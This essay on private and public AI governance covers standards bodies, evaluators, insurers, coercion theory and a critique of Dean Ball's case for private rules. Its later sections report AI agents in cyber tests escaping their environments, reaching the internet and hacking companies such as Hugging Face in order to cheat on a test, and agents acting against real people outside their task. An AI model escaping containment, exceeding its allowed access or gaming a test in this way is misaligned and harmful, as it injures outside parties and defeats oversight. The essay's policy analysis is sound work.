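# Private AI governance bodies and formal government: who makes the rules, who checks, and who may compel

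## Private bodies, public bodies and the tasks of governing AI

AI governance means making rules for how people build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence, and getting people to follow them. Governments do part of this through statutes, agencies and courts. Organisations outside government do much of the rest. Committees write technical standards, AI companies form associations, research groups test models, and insurers decide which risks to cover and at what price. The division matters because companies and the few groups that test their models have most of the technical knowledge about advanced models, but only the state may lawfully use force.

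In *On Private Governance*, a January 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the American policy analyst Dean Ball defines governing as "the intellectual task of setting rules for how systems and resources should be ...", together with enforcing those rules, settling disputes about how they apply, and holding to account whoever disobeys. He defines private governance as "all the governing activity that happens outside of formal governments". This definition is broad enough to include both a family's house rules and the institutions that run financial markets, and it does not specify how closely a government supervises. Insurance is one of Ball's examples, since insurers govern their customers' conduct while public regulators oversee the insurers.

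Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the definition and clarifies that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely. A governing body sometimes bans a practice, but more often it discourages one course of action with fines or damages, or encourages another with legal protection or easier entry to a market. Ball wrote both pieces as an advocate of private governance, while holding a post at Fathom, a non-profit that works on the subject, but the definitions are sound whether or not one accepts the case for private governance.

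Private governance also differs from government by industry in who controls the rules. Ball concedes in Hyperdimensional that nobody can answer the open questions of AI governance without the companies that build the systems. But a private body can give seats to people from other parts of society, and several such bodies can compete or divide the work between them. A company with its own safety policy governs itself, and so do AI companies that run an association together. A testing organisation whose directors, staff and income do not depend on AI companies is private but not controlled by the industry. Real bodies often fall in between. On formal standards committees, for instance, many delegates work for companies that will later have to apply the standard. Whether a body is private is therefore a poor guide to whose interests its rules serve. Judging that requires looking at who holds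 the seats, who votes and who provides the money.

### Six tasks

Ball's definition combines jobs that different organisations can do. Governing AI can be divided into six tasks. The right-hand column applies each task to the same hypothetical rule, a duty to test new models for the help they could give to cyberattackers.

| Task | What it involves | In the cyber-testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Deciding which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable | How much help to an attacker is too much? |
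| Writing technical rules | Turning a goal into requirements and methods | Which tests, with what tools and how many attempts? |
| Checking compliance | Finding out whether a developer meets the requirements | Did the developer run the tests properly, and does an outsider get the same result? |
| Judging disputes | Deciding what a rule means in a contested case | Who is right if the developer says the test overstates the model's ability? |
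| Imposing sanctions | Making disobedience costly | What happens to a developer that skips the tests? |
| Stopping an activity in an emergency | Halting something before the ordinary process has run its course | Who can take the model offline tonight? |

Setting goals is a separate task from writing technical rules because it means choosing which risks a society will bear, while writing the rules is mostly engineering. An engineer who picks a pass mark is also making a small policy choice, however. Emergency stops are separate from sanctions because a sanction follows a finding that somebody broke a rule, while a stop may be needed when the evidence is still thin and nobody has done anything wrong.

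### The organisations that do the work

Formal standards organisations are the oldest of the private bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through delegations from national standards bodies and publish ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The standard is voluntary, but a company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies. Two European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to accompany the European Union's AI Act, and EU law can give such standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 does not have by itself.

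An industry forum is accountable to its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to identify good safety practice and share information with one another and with policymakers. It has no authority over companies that don't join.

Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group in California, produce evidence about AI systems. METR measures how well they carry out long tasks without human help, and it needs developers' permission to access unreleased models. Commercial firms sell similar work. Insurers govern through price, since they can make tests a condition of cover or charge more to customers who refuse them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

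Some public bodies have technical staff but no power to regulate. The best known is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI unit began as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a statement of the unit's remit, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. The remit includes no power to compel a company. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, also tests advanced models but cannot order a developer to change one.

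These two bodies show that being public is different from having coercive power. An opinion from CAISSI binds nobody, whereas a private insurer's refusal may keep a product off the market. Technical bodies inside government can also differ in how close they are to politics. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, closer to where it makes AI policy. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Being closer to policymakers may help an evaluator get its findings heard, but it may also make outsiders trust those findings less. Private evaluators may have other weaknesses, but they do not have that particular problem.

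### A cyber-testing rule from goal to shutdown

The United States has a voluntary rule close to the imagined one. President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

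The first task is setting the goal, and the order relies on a public official to do it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines which models count as "covered frontier models" in consultation with other officials. A private body could draw a similar line, as developers do in their own safety policies. But the hospitals and banks that would suffer the attacks have no vote in those policies. Because the decision sets how much risk other people are exposed to, elected government has a claim to make it that expertise alone does not give.

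Private bodies have most to offer in writing the tests. An October 2026 project in a neighbouring field shows how they can divide the work with government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the company Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale brought experience in building evaluations. Scale then ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

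Public bodies write technical rules as well. NIST is taking comments from anyone until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. By contrast, the cyber framework's benchmarking process is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. Some secrecy is defensible, since a published test of hacking ability can teach hacking and, as Fenkell said of DualChem, models must never have seen the questions. But secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding the mistakes.

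Almost any of the technical bodies could check compliance. CAISSI could run unclassified tests, the NSA could run classified ones, and METR or a commercial evaluator could repeat the developer's own tests. American lawmakers have been moving towards outside checks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would require independent audits. Other proposals would have government license private verifiers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans put forward by September.

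Executive Order 14409 has drawn criticism for giving two tasks to one body. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside who could catch an error. Liu proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as those run by the non-profit MITRE and by MIT, as separate assessors. They have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The proposal would make the process slower, as Liu admits, but it answers the objection without requiring the government to publish its tests. Because private institutions would do this work with public money, they are hard to classify as either public or private.

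Testing AI for dangerous capabilities can cause harm, whoever does it. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most evaluations, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. If developers are required to test for dangerous abilities, they therefore also need rules on how to test safely, and someone has to check that they follow those rules too.

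Private bodies routinely handle disputes over a developer's result. Certifiers hear appeals, and companies can agree in a contract to accept an arbitrator's decision. The arbitrator's authority comes from that agreement, so it does not extend to a company that never signed, whereas a court does not need the company's consent. Under its closing provisions, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so the order gives no appeal to a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer's practical remedy is not to take part.

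The order does not penalise developers for staying out either, and it rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Private bodies could supply some pressure. Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) describes arrangements ranging from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks and audits, whose sanctions work through membership, certification and access to markets. An association can expel a developer that skipped its tests, and an insurer can stop covering it. These sanctions work only to the extent that the developer needs what the private body withholds, and a rich company with eager customers may not need it much. Fines and prosecutions do not depend on that need. The order directs the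 Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, not developers who stay out.

The emergency stop was used on 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the voluntary order, when the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for every user, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government cited national security and acted through export control, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The administration had disclaimed any power to license new models, but its export control order took two of them off the market. By 1 July it had lifted the restrictions, which ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude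 models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) tied to cybersecurity concerns.

Private bodies can also stop some activities. Any organisation can halt its own work, as the AI Security Institute did with its tests, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the models unprompted. A cloud provider might cut off a customer's computing if their contract allowed it. An evaluator can only warn others. Some activities can't be stopped by anyone. For example, NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anybody can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, and no order can recall those copies.

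A private body with the necessary skill and access can write a good test and run it well. It is in a much weaker position when a developer rejects the verdict, ignores the penalty and keeps the model running, because that developer never agreed to obey it. We therefore need to ask which of the six tasks require public authority and which require only a competent body that others have reason to trust.

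## What coercive power is

People often cite coercive power to explain why a government can deal with a defiant developer when a private body usually can't. Philosophers and lawyers define coercion in several ways, and some cases that come up often in AI policy count as coercion under some definitions but not others. Examples are an insurer that won't cover an untested model and a law that shields audited companies from lawsuits.

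### Force in reserve

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that, within a particular territory, successfully claims the sole right to use physical force or decide who else may. A bouncer, for example, can carry a drunk customer out of a nightclub because the law allows it. Weber called force the means specific to the state, though not its normal or only means.

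Coercive power is the power to take people's property, imprison them or stop their work by force of law, even if they refuse to cooperate. Most enforcement against companies involves no visible force. A regulator imposes a fine and the company pays. If it doesn't, a court can order its bank to hand over the money, and if the staff hide the assets, officers can search the building and arrest anyone who obstructs them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* discusses, defined force by what happens to people however "bloody-minded" they are. This suggests a practical test, which is what others can still do to a developer that refuses at every stage. An industry association can expel the developer, which takes away only what the association gave. A state can take the developer's own money, seize its machines, imprison its managers or send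 officers to stop the work. On Weber's account, a private body can have coercive power only if the state lends it, and the power ends at the border unless another state helps.

### Threats and offers

Weber's definition identifies who holds the means of force, but not when one person coerces another. The American philosopher Robert Nozick took up that question in a 1969 essay, "Coercion", which has shaped most later work. Suppose an official wants to stop a developer from training a model without a certificate. On a slightly simplified version of Nozick's account, the official coerces the developer if all of these hold:

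1. The official aims to keep the developer from training without a certificate.
2. The official communicates a claim to the developer.
3. The claim is that, if the developer goes ahead, the official will bring about a consequence that makes training less attractive than not training.
4. The developer finds the claim credible.
5. The developer does not train the model.
6. Part of the developer's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

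Coercion in this sense can occur without coercive power. *Coercion* (2026), a set of course notes on Nozick, points out that a successful bluff coerces even though the bluffer could never have carried out the threat. Conversely, on Nozick's account, a government with a full range of penalties coerces nobody if every developer would have obtained the certificate anyway. His account also excludes direct force, so officers who unplug a data centre do not coerce its owner.

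Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, contrasts Nozick's "pressure" approach with one based on the coercer's power to enforce decisions about what others do. Anderson's approach suits governments better because it covers both the standing threat of a criminal law and an officer physically shutting down an AI system.

Nozick's conditions also require a way to tell threats from offers. "I'll shoot you unless you pay" and "I'll pay you if you work" both make a consequence depend on what another person does. Nozick distinguished them by comparing the outcomes with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than at the baseline. It is an offer if refusing would leave them as well off as at the baseline and accepting would leave them better off. A robber makes a threat because a pedestrian who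 refuses gets shot, when normally she would have walked home. A travel agent makes an offer because a customer who declines simply has no holiday, as before.

But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and then proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on the subject, always used the moral baseline. On his view, a threat proposes to leave people worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

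A moral baseline makes it hard to describe justified coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, gives the example of a police officer who tells someone to drop a gun or be shot. The threat is legitimate, so on a strictly moralised view it is not coercive. By the same reasoning, a just law on AI testing would coerce nobody, even if police enforced it. Some people do describe laws they support this way. Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007) reports a questionnaire sent to 659 economists who had signed a statement in favour of raising the minimum wage, so the sample was not neutral. Of the 95 who replied, more than half denied that the minimum wage law was coercive in any significant sense. Yet an employer who pays less than the minimum faces the same penalties whether or not economists approve of the law.

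### Hale's objection and the replies

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American legal theorist Robert Hale reviewed a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to prevent private compulsion and, with some exceptions, to leave industry alone. Hale replied that Carver's system was full of coercion, much of it from private owners using rights that the state enforced. He complained that people deny an act is coercive when they consider it innocent.

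Hale argued that when the state protects property, it prevents violence but also forbids anyone except the owner to use it, even peacefully. The owner can lift this ban for one person and keep it for another, and can charge for lifting it. The price may be five cents for a bag of peanuts. A person with no property faces a much harder bargain. Other people own all the food around him and the land where he might grow more. They want money, which he can get only by accepting some employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces him into working for factory owners.

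Workers and customers can apply pressure in return, by withholding their labour or their money. "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," Hale wrote. He wanted "coercion" to carry no moral judgement, since otherwise people would call a form of pressure coercive because they disapproved of it, and then disapprove of it because it was coercive. He also argued that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would change who was in charge of the constraint exercised with government help, but would not increase it.

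Hale's argument also applies to AI. A cloud provider can turn away an uncertified developer because the law forbids the developer to use the provider's machines without permission. A certifier can withhold its mark because trademark law stops others from copying it, and a customer whose contract promises certified models can ask a court to enforce it. Some private power depends less on the law. Hale noted that the law neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold their services, and an evaluator who declines to test a model is using the same power.

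The philosopher Matt Zwolinski replies to Hale in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that the law also forbids taking someone's kidney without consent, so on Hale's reasoning anyone who keeps both kidneys coerces a patient dying for lack of one. Zwolinski thinks this looks like a reductio. I doubt it would have troubled Hale, who could accept the conclusion and repeat that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

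Zwolinski's other objection is stronger. If coercion is everywhere, the word no longer distinguishes the arrangements worth criticising. But he also rejects the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, because that view can't explain what is wrong with a monopoly. He grants that markets coerce and asks how much it matters in each case. A competitive market with an adequate safety net gives people alternatives, protects their vital interests and disperses power, whereas a company town may do none of these.

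Hale's argument also leaves one difference between insurers and regulators intact. State force backs an insurer's right to keep its money, but the insurer does not command that force. It can refuse to deal with a developer and ask a court to uphold the refusal, but it can't fine a developer that goes without insurance. A regulator with the necessary legal powers can fine even a developer that wants nothing from it. It therefore makes sense to reserve "coercive power" for enforcement by legal right and to call pressure from insurers and customers "economic pressure", as long as nobody assumes economic pressure is always mild.

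Wright argues in *How to Do Away With Coercion in the Law* that the law should drop the word "coercion" because it has no reasonably determinate idea of coercion and doesn't need one. Mitchell Berman's 2002 article on coercion claims, which Kiener discusses, denies that one conception fits every context. For example, pressure that counts as wrongful interference may still be too weak to cancel someone's consent to a contract. Both views are reasons to look past the label and ask what happens to a developer that refuses, who imposes that consequence, and what the developer was entitled to beforehand.

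### One rulebook in five worlds

A hypothetical private certifier has a rulebook for testing whether AI models help cyberattackers. Its staff, tests, fees and pass mark are the same in five scenarios, which differ only in what other people do with the certificate.

| World | What a developer loses by refusing | Does coercive power back the certificate? | Threat or offer, on Nozick's approach | Who coerces, on Hale's view |
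|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Optional label | A mark that nobody asks for | No | At most an offer | The certifier, trivially |
| 2. Market demand | Insurance and large customers | No | Usually an offer | Insurers and customers |
| 3. Legal shield | Protection from some lawsuits | Only indirectly: the state enforces the damages | An offer if existing liability is a fair baseline | The state and people who can sue |
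| 4. Government purchasing | Public contracts | No | Usually an offer | The government as a buyer |
| 5. Legal requirement | Permission to train the model | Yes, the state's | A threat, unless the baseline is moral and the law just | The state, acting on the certifier's decision |

In world 1, a developer that skips the tests doesn't get a mark, but it didn't need one. Nozick describes a similar case in which a listener says they will turn off their hearing aid if the speaker says another word. A speaker who continues isn't heard but suffers no harm, so the listener hasn't coerced anyone.

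In World 2, a new customer who asks for the certificate is making an offer, since nobody owed the developer a sale. The case is less clear when an insurer that has covered the developer for years adds the demand at renewal. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a drug dealer who has always charged $20 and now also wants the buyer to beat someone up. That is a threat when measured against their usual dealings. According to the same course's notes on his work, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to this kind of baseline because a merchant who raises prices is merely making a worse offer. Frankfurt's view seems right for an insurer in a competitive market, which never promised to keep renewing on the same terms.

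The insurer's motive also matters. If it stops covering untested models because it expects to lose money on them, Nozick would treat its announcement as a warning, since it would do the same anyway. If it would gladly cover them but refuses in order to push developers into testing, it comes closer to making a threat. Joan McGregor, a philosopher also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, focuses instead on bargaining power. She finds coercion in a market when the weaker party has nowhere else to go, the stronger party influences whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, and the stronger party exploits this. One dominant insurer might meet that test where twenty competing insurers would not. If the law makes insurance compulsory and every insurer demands the certificate, the developer is in practice in world 5, even if no statute mentions certificates.

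In World 4, the state acts as a large customer. Officials can withhold a contract from a company that doesn't meet their conditions, but no company has a general right to the government's business, so a condition is normally an offer rather than a threat. This is less clear when the government is the only buyer or when the condition reaches beyond the purchase. A ministry that requires tests on the model it is buying is protecting itself, but if it requires them on every model the company sells, it is using public money to regulate. Officials also hold powers that other customers lack, so a purchasing condition may carry an unspoken threat.

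In world 5 the state coerces under every definition above, except possibly one with a strictly moral baseline. Unlike the state, the certifier still has no officers and can't imprison anybody, and Hyperdimensional relies on this difference to argue for flexible private rules. But the certifier's refusal now makes training the model unlawful, so it has a large say in when the state uses force.

### When a legal shield is an offer

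World 3 resembles proposals already before American legislatures. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, who favour such schemes, describes an Ohio bill under which a developer that submits to a licensed verifier would earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would then assume the developer had been careful until the injured person showed otherwise.

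The state coerces developers even before anyone offers them a liability shield. If a court awards damages and the developer won't pay, officers can take the money. The question is whether the certificate adds another threat. Suppose that under the old law a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and certification costs $2 million. A legislature could pass any of three statutes.

| Statute | Yearly cost without a certificate | Yearly cost with a certificate | Compared with the old law |
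|---|---|---|---|
| Keep liability as it is and add a shield | $10 million | $4 million in damages + $2 million = $6 million | An offer |
| Triple liability and add a strong shield | $30 million | $4 million in damages + $2 million = $6 million | A threat combined with an offer |
| Triple liability and add a weak shield | $30 million | $10 million in damages + $2 million = $12 million | A threat |

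These verdicts take the old law as the baseline, but the old law may be unfair. If the developer carelessly causes $10 million of harm a year, it has no good claim to keep the $10 million, and a shield added to the existing law is an offer. Legislators did not create developers' liability to sell certificates. Hadfield and Freedman point out that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, already imposes a duty of reasonable care, and that people are already suing AI developers over self-harm that chatbots facilitated.

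Different facts would change the answer. If the harm is really $30 million and the old law left victims to bear most of it, tripling liability corrects an injustice, and on a moral baseline even the weak shield is an offer. Or much of the original $10 million might pay for lawyers who defend careful developers against groundless claims. The developer should not have had to bear that cost, so a government that lifts it only in exchange for certification is setting a condition on relief it arguably owes. Nozick's rule of using the recipient's preferred baseline is little help here, because it would let a company that had been leaving its victims uncompensated call any tightening of the law a threat.

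The legislature's reasons for raising liability are a better guide to whether it is coercing developers. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) argues that an offer can coerce when the person making it also blocks a better option. Its example is an employer who offers miserable wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. A legislature that raises liability only to drive developers towards the certifier is acting like that employer. A legislature that would want the same liability even if no certifier existed is not, and its liability shield gives developers an option they had no prior right to.

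The shield also affects people who receive no proposal, because an injured person has to overcome the presumption whether or not she agreed to the scheme. On Nozick's definition nobody has coerced her, but in Hale's terms the state has weakened her weapon against the developer. In the first statute, the developer's expected damages fall from $10 million to $4 million. If the tests make its models safer, part of the $6 million drop is harm that never happens, and the rest is compensation that injured people no longer collect.

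## The argument that bodies without coercive power can be left freer

A certifier can't send officers to a developer's data centre. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball treats this as an advantage. Because private bodies can't imprison anyone, he argues, society can let them change their rules quickly and make mistakes that it could not tolerate in a government. Set out step by step, his January 2025 argument is:

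1. Governments may seize people's property, imprison them and even take their lives.
2. Stable, predictable law should bind anyone who holds such power.
3. So governments should not have sweeping power to change the rules quickly.
4. Private bodies have no right to seize property, imprison or kill.
5. So private bodies can safely change their rules quickly and experiment.
6. Nobody yet knows how to govern AI, so the rules for it will have to change quickly.
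7. So much of AI governance should, for now, be private.

Ball wants America to rely on private governance "just as much, if not more" than on government rules. He still wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies, and he admits that trusting the AI field to help govern itself is a risk.

Private bodies' lack of coercive power doesn't by itself show that they can safely experiment. Coercive power may be a good reason for stable rules without being the only one. Ball needs a further premise, that a body without coercive power can't do much harm by changing its rules quickly.

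### Ball's later statements

The *Framework* that followed in April 2025 relies mainly on other arguments. Ball argues that agencies are slow to adopt new technology, that Congress may underfund them, and that companies would hesitate to share secrets with a regulator that might use them against the company. He also objects to giving one organisation a monopoly on regulation, because professions and industries that AI threatens could all lobby it to hold the technology back. None of these points depends on who may imprison people, so they would not be undermined if the argument from coercive power failed.

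Ball does not object to public statutes as such either. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that frontier AI statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

In June 2026 Ball had a new example of unpredictable state power. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the executive order on cyber testing, voluntary on paper, had created a licensing regime in practice. He cited OpenAI's apparent decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, as well as the order against Anthropic. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises his remedy. Federal law would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks,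 private auditors would check each company against its own framework, and the government would certify the auditors without reviewing models itself.

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same month, Ball says he fears that a government monopoly on frontier AI would threaten civil liberties, no matter who was president. He was about to join OpenAI, which has a stake in who inspects it. But he had published the argument from coercive power well over a year earlier, and its premises can be tested regardless of who employs him.

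### Whether governments can change rules quickly

Governments have several ways to move fast, although Ball says nobody associates flexibility, agility and openness to experiment with them. An agency can issue guidance on how it reads an existing law, usually without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Guidance doesn't bind companies by itself, but many follow it to stay out of trouble. A legislature can set a goal and delegate the details to an official, who can revise them without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would work partly this way. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce with narrow powers to make rules after public notice and comment. Three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, would have 180-day deadlines. That is quick for a regulator but may still be too slow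 for AI, since SmarterX's account of Ball's essay suggests that a safety standard could be obsolete within two or three months.

Emergency orders are much faster than any private standards committee. The June export control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced its compliance the same day.

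But the same order is good evidence for Ball's worry about fast-moving coercive power. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic stood to lose from the order and so had reason to criticise it, but it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected that this order did not come from a transparent, fair statutory process. Customers also had to adapt twice in under three weeks, once when access ended and again when it returned. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality.

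The problem with the June order was its unpredictability, but a government can act both quickly and predictably. A statute can set out who may act, on what evidence, for how long and who reviews the decision, while the orders made under it change with the facts. On 6 January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 Boeing 737 Max 9 aircraft, the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. Airlines couldn't have foreseen the accident, but they already knew the agency could ground unsafe aircraft, and its order required an inspection before the aircraft could return to service.

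Some public bodies also have considerable day-to-day flexibility. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* examines supervision, in which governments give regulatory staff the power to gather information and wide discretion in how they use it. These officials sometimes have little accountability, yet they often work effectively. The paper would still limit supervision to cases where no other approach can meet the objective, where supervision could succeed, and where the objective matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Bank supervision is one example, and Ball himself likens private AI governance to it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. But bank supervisors are mostly public officials backed by coercive power. If the comparison is sound, flexible oversight and coercive power can coexist, at least under strict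 conditions.

### What quick private rules cost

Rules that change quickly also burden the people who depend on them, even if nobody can be jailed for breaking them. Suppose insurers require a certificate that costs $2 million, and the certifier revises its tests every three months and makes every developer retake them, raising the yearly bill to $8 million. A large developer can pay that, but a start-up may have to close. Developers may also delay their own safety work because they don't know what the next version will require.

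Private rules can come from organizations that were not set up to make rules. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the chip company Nvidia's software platform for running computations on its processors. CUDA became a standard simply because so many people used it, and at one point it was virtually indispensable for training advanced models. Nvidia could have disrupted much of the AI industry by abruptly changing CUDA's terms, even though it had no power to use force.

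Ball is partly right. A developer that loses a private certificate may be able to go to another certifier, while someone sentenced to prison has no such alternative. Private rules can therefore usually be changed through less formal procedures than criminal law. How much less formal depends on how many people rely on the rules and how hard it is to leave, so a dominant certifier may need stricter procedures than a minor government office that only gives advice.

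Unlike developers, members of the public can't switch to another certifier. If a certifier quietly drops a difficult test, the developer saves money, while the people the model might harm are left with a weaker check. The certifier's ability to change rules quickly helps them only if someone notices when the rules get worse.

### Experiments that can go badly wrong

Ball argues that AI policy should not start with regulation, and compares the present to a spacecraft on its way to found a colony on Mars. The crew has to work out how to get food, water and energy, so he thinks it would be bizarre to begin with environmental permits. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that the comparison assumes bad environmental rules won't kill the colonists. If an industrialist planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply, environmental rules would quickly become a priority. The reader argues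 that Ball should distinguish AI regulation that resembles routine permitting from proposals meant to prevent deaths.

Private experiments can also harm people who never agreed to them. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 that ran AI agents with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm in an effort to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two private research groups. OpenAI's lack of any right to seize or imprison did not protect Hugging Face. The aftermath also shows private governance working, since private researchers established the scale of the attack and the news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, where it found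 three intrusions that nobody had noticed.

Whether experimenting with rules is worthwhile depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose ten certifiers each try a different rulebook and one proves useless. If the result is a run of small frauds, some victims lose money, but the other certifiers learn from the mistake and developers switch to a better rulebook. The nine good rulebooks can't contain the harm, however, if the failure lets a model help someone make a pandemic virus. For harms of that size, there is a strong case for a minimum standard that every certifier must meet, though certifiers could still experiment above it.

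Uncertainty about AI doesn't necessarily favour private rules either. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term, but want them to use the time to build their own capacity to act. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement, but a bad private arrangement could also be locked in. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, a broadly friendly critique, Leicht warns that once private bodies handle the most pressing questions, politicians will have less reason to maintain public staff who could intervene later. Leicht thinks government would need those staff precisely for the most dangerous deployments.

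### The dilemma of borrowed power

The state can enforce what private bodies decide, which weakens the claim that they lack coercive power. The American legal scholar Louis Jaffe argued in "Law Making by Private Groups" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1937) that private groups already make binding law. A union and an employer, for example, can agree on wages that apply even to workers who voted against the union. Jaffe thought that statutes openly giving law-making power to private groups exposed a practice that lawyers had preferred to obscure. He did not consider such delegation incompatible with law, although American courts have limited how far legislatures may delegate.

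Jaffe's view supports Ball's argument in one way: if private law-making is common, a certifier that writes rules for AI developers is not unusual. But it also weakens the argument, because if those rules are law in practice, people bound by them can reasonably ask for the protections they expect from law, such as knowing the rules in advance and being able to contest a decision.

A private body that nobody has to obey can revise its rules freely, but AI developers may ignore it. Developers have to pay attention once the law gives force to the body's verdicts, but the body is then using the state's power, so the argument that it can be left freer because it lacks coercive power no longer applies.

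Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the recent "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading AI companies that sets out a path towards self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. A company can decline to sign such a document, or sign it and later change its mind.

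Voluntary rules sometimes work very well. Mueller and Yoo point out that standards, most of them voluntary, have become the main way of governing digital technologies such as the internet and mobile networks. But this success is weaker evidence for voluntary safety rules than it first appears. A company that ignores an internet standard soon has a product that can't connect to anyone else's, whereas a product that ignores a safety standard may work perfectly well for its customers while other people bear the added risk. Mueller and Yoo list the fact that standards are nonbinding among their drawbacks, and defend them as a "second-best" choice, to be compared with real governments instead of ideal ones.

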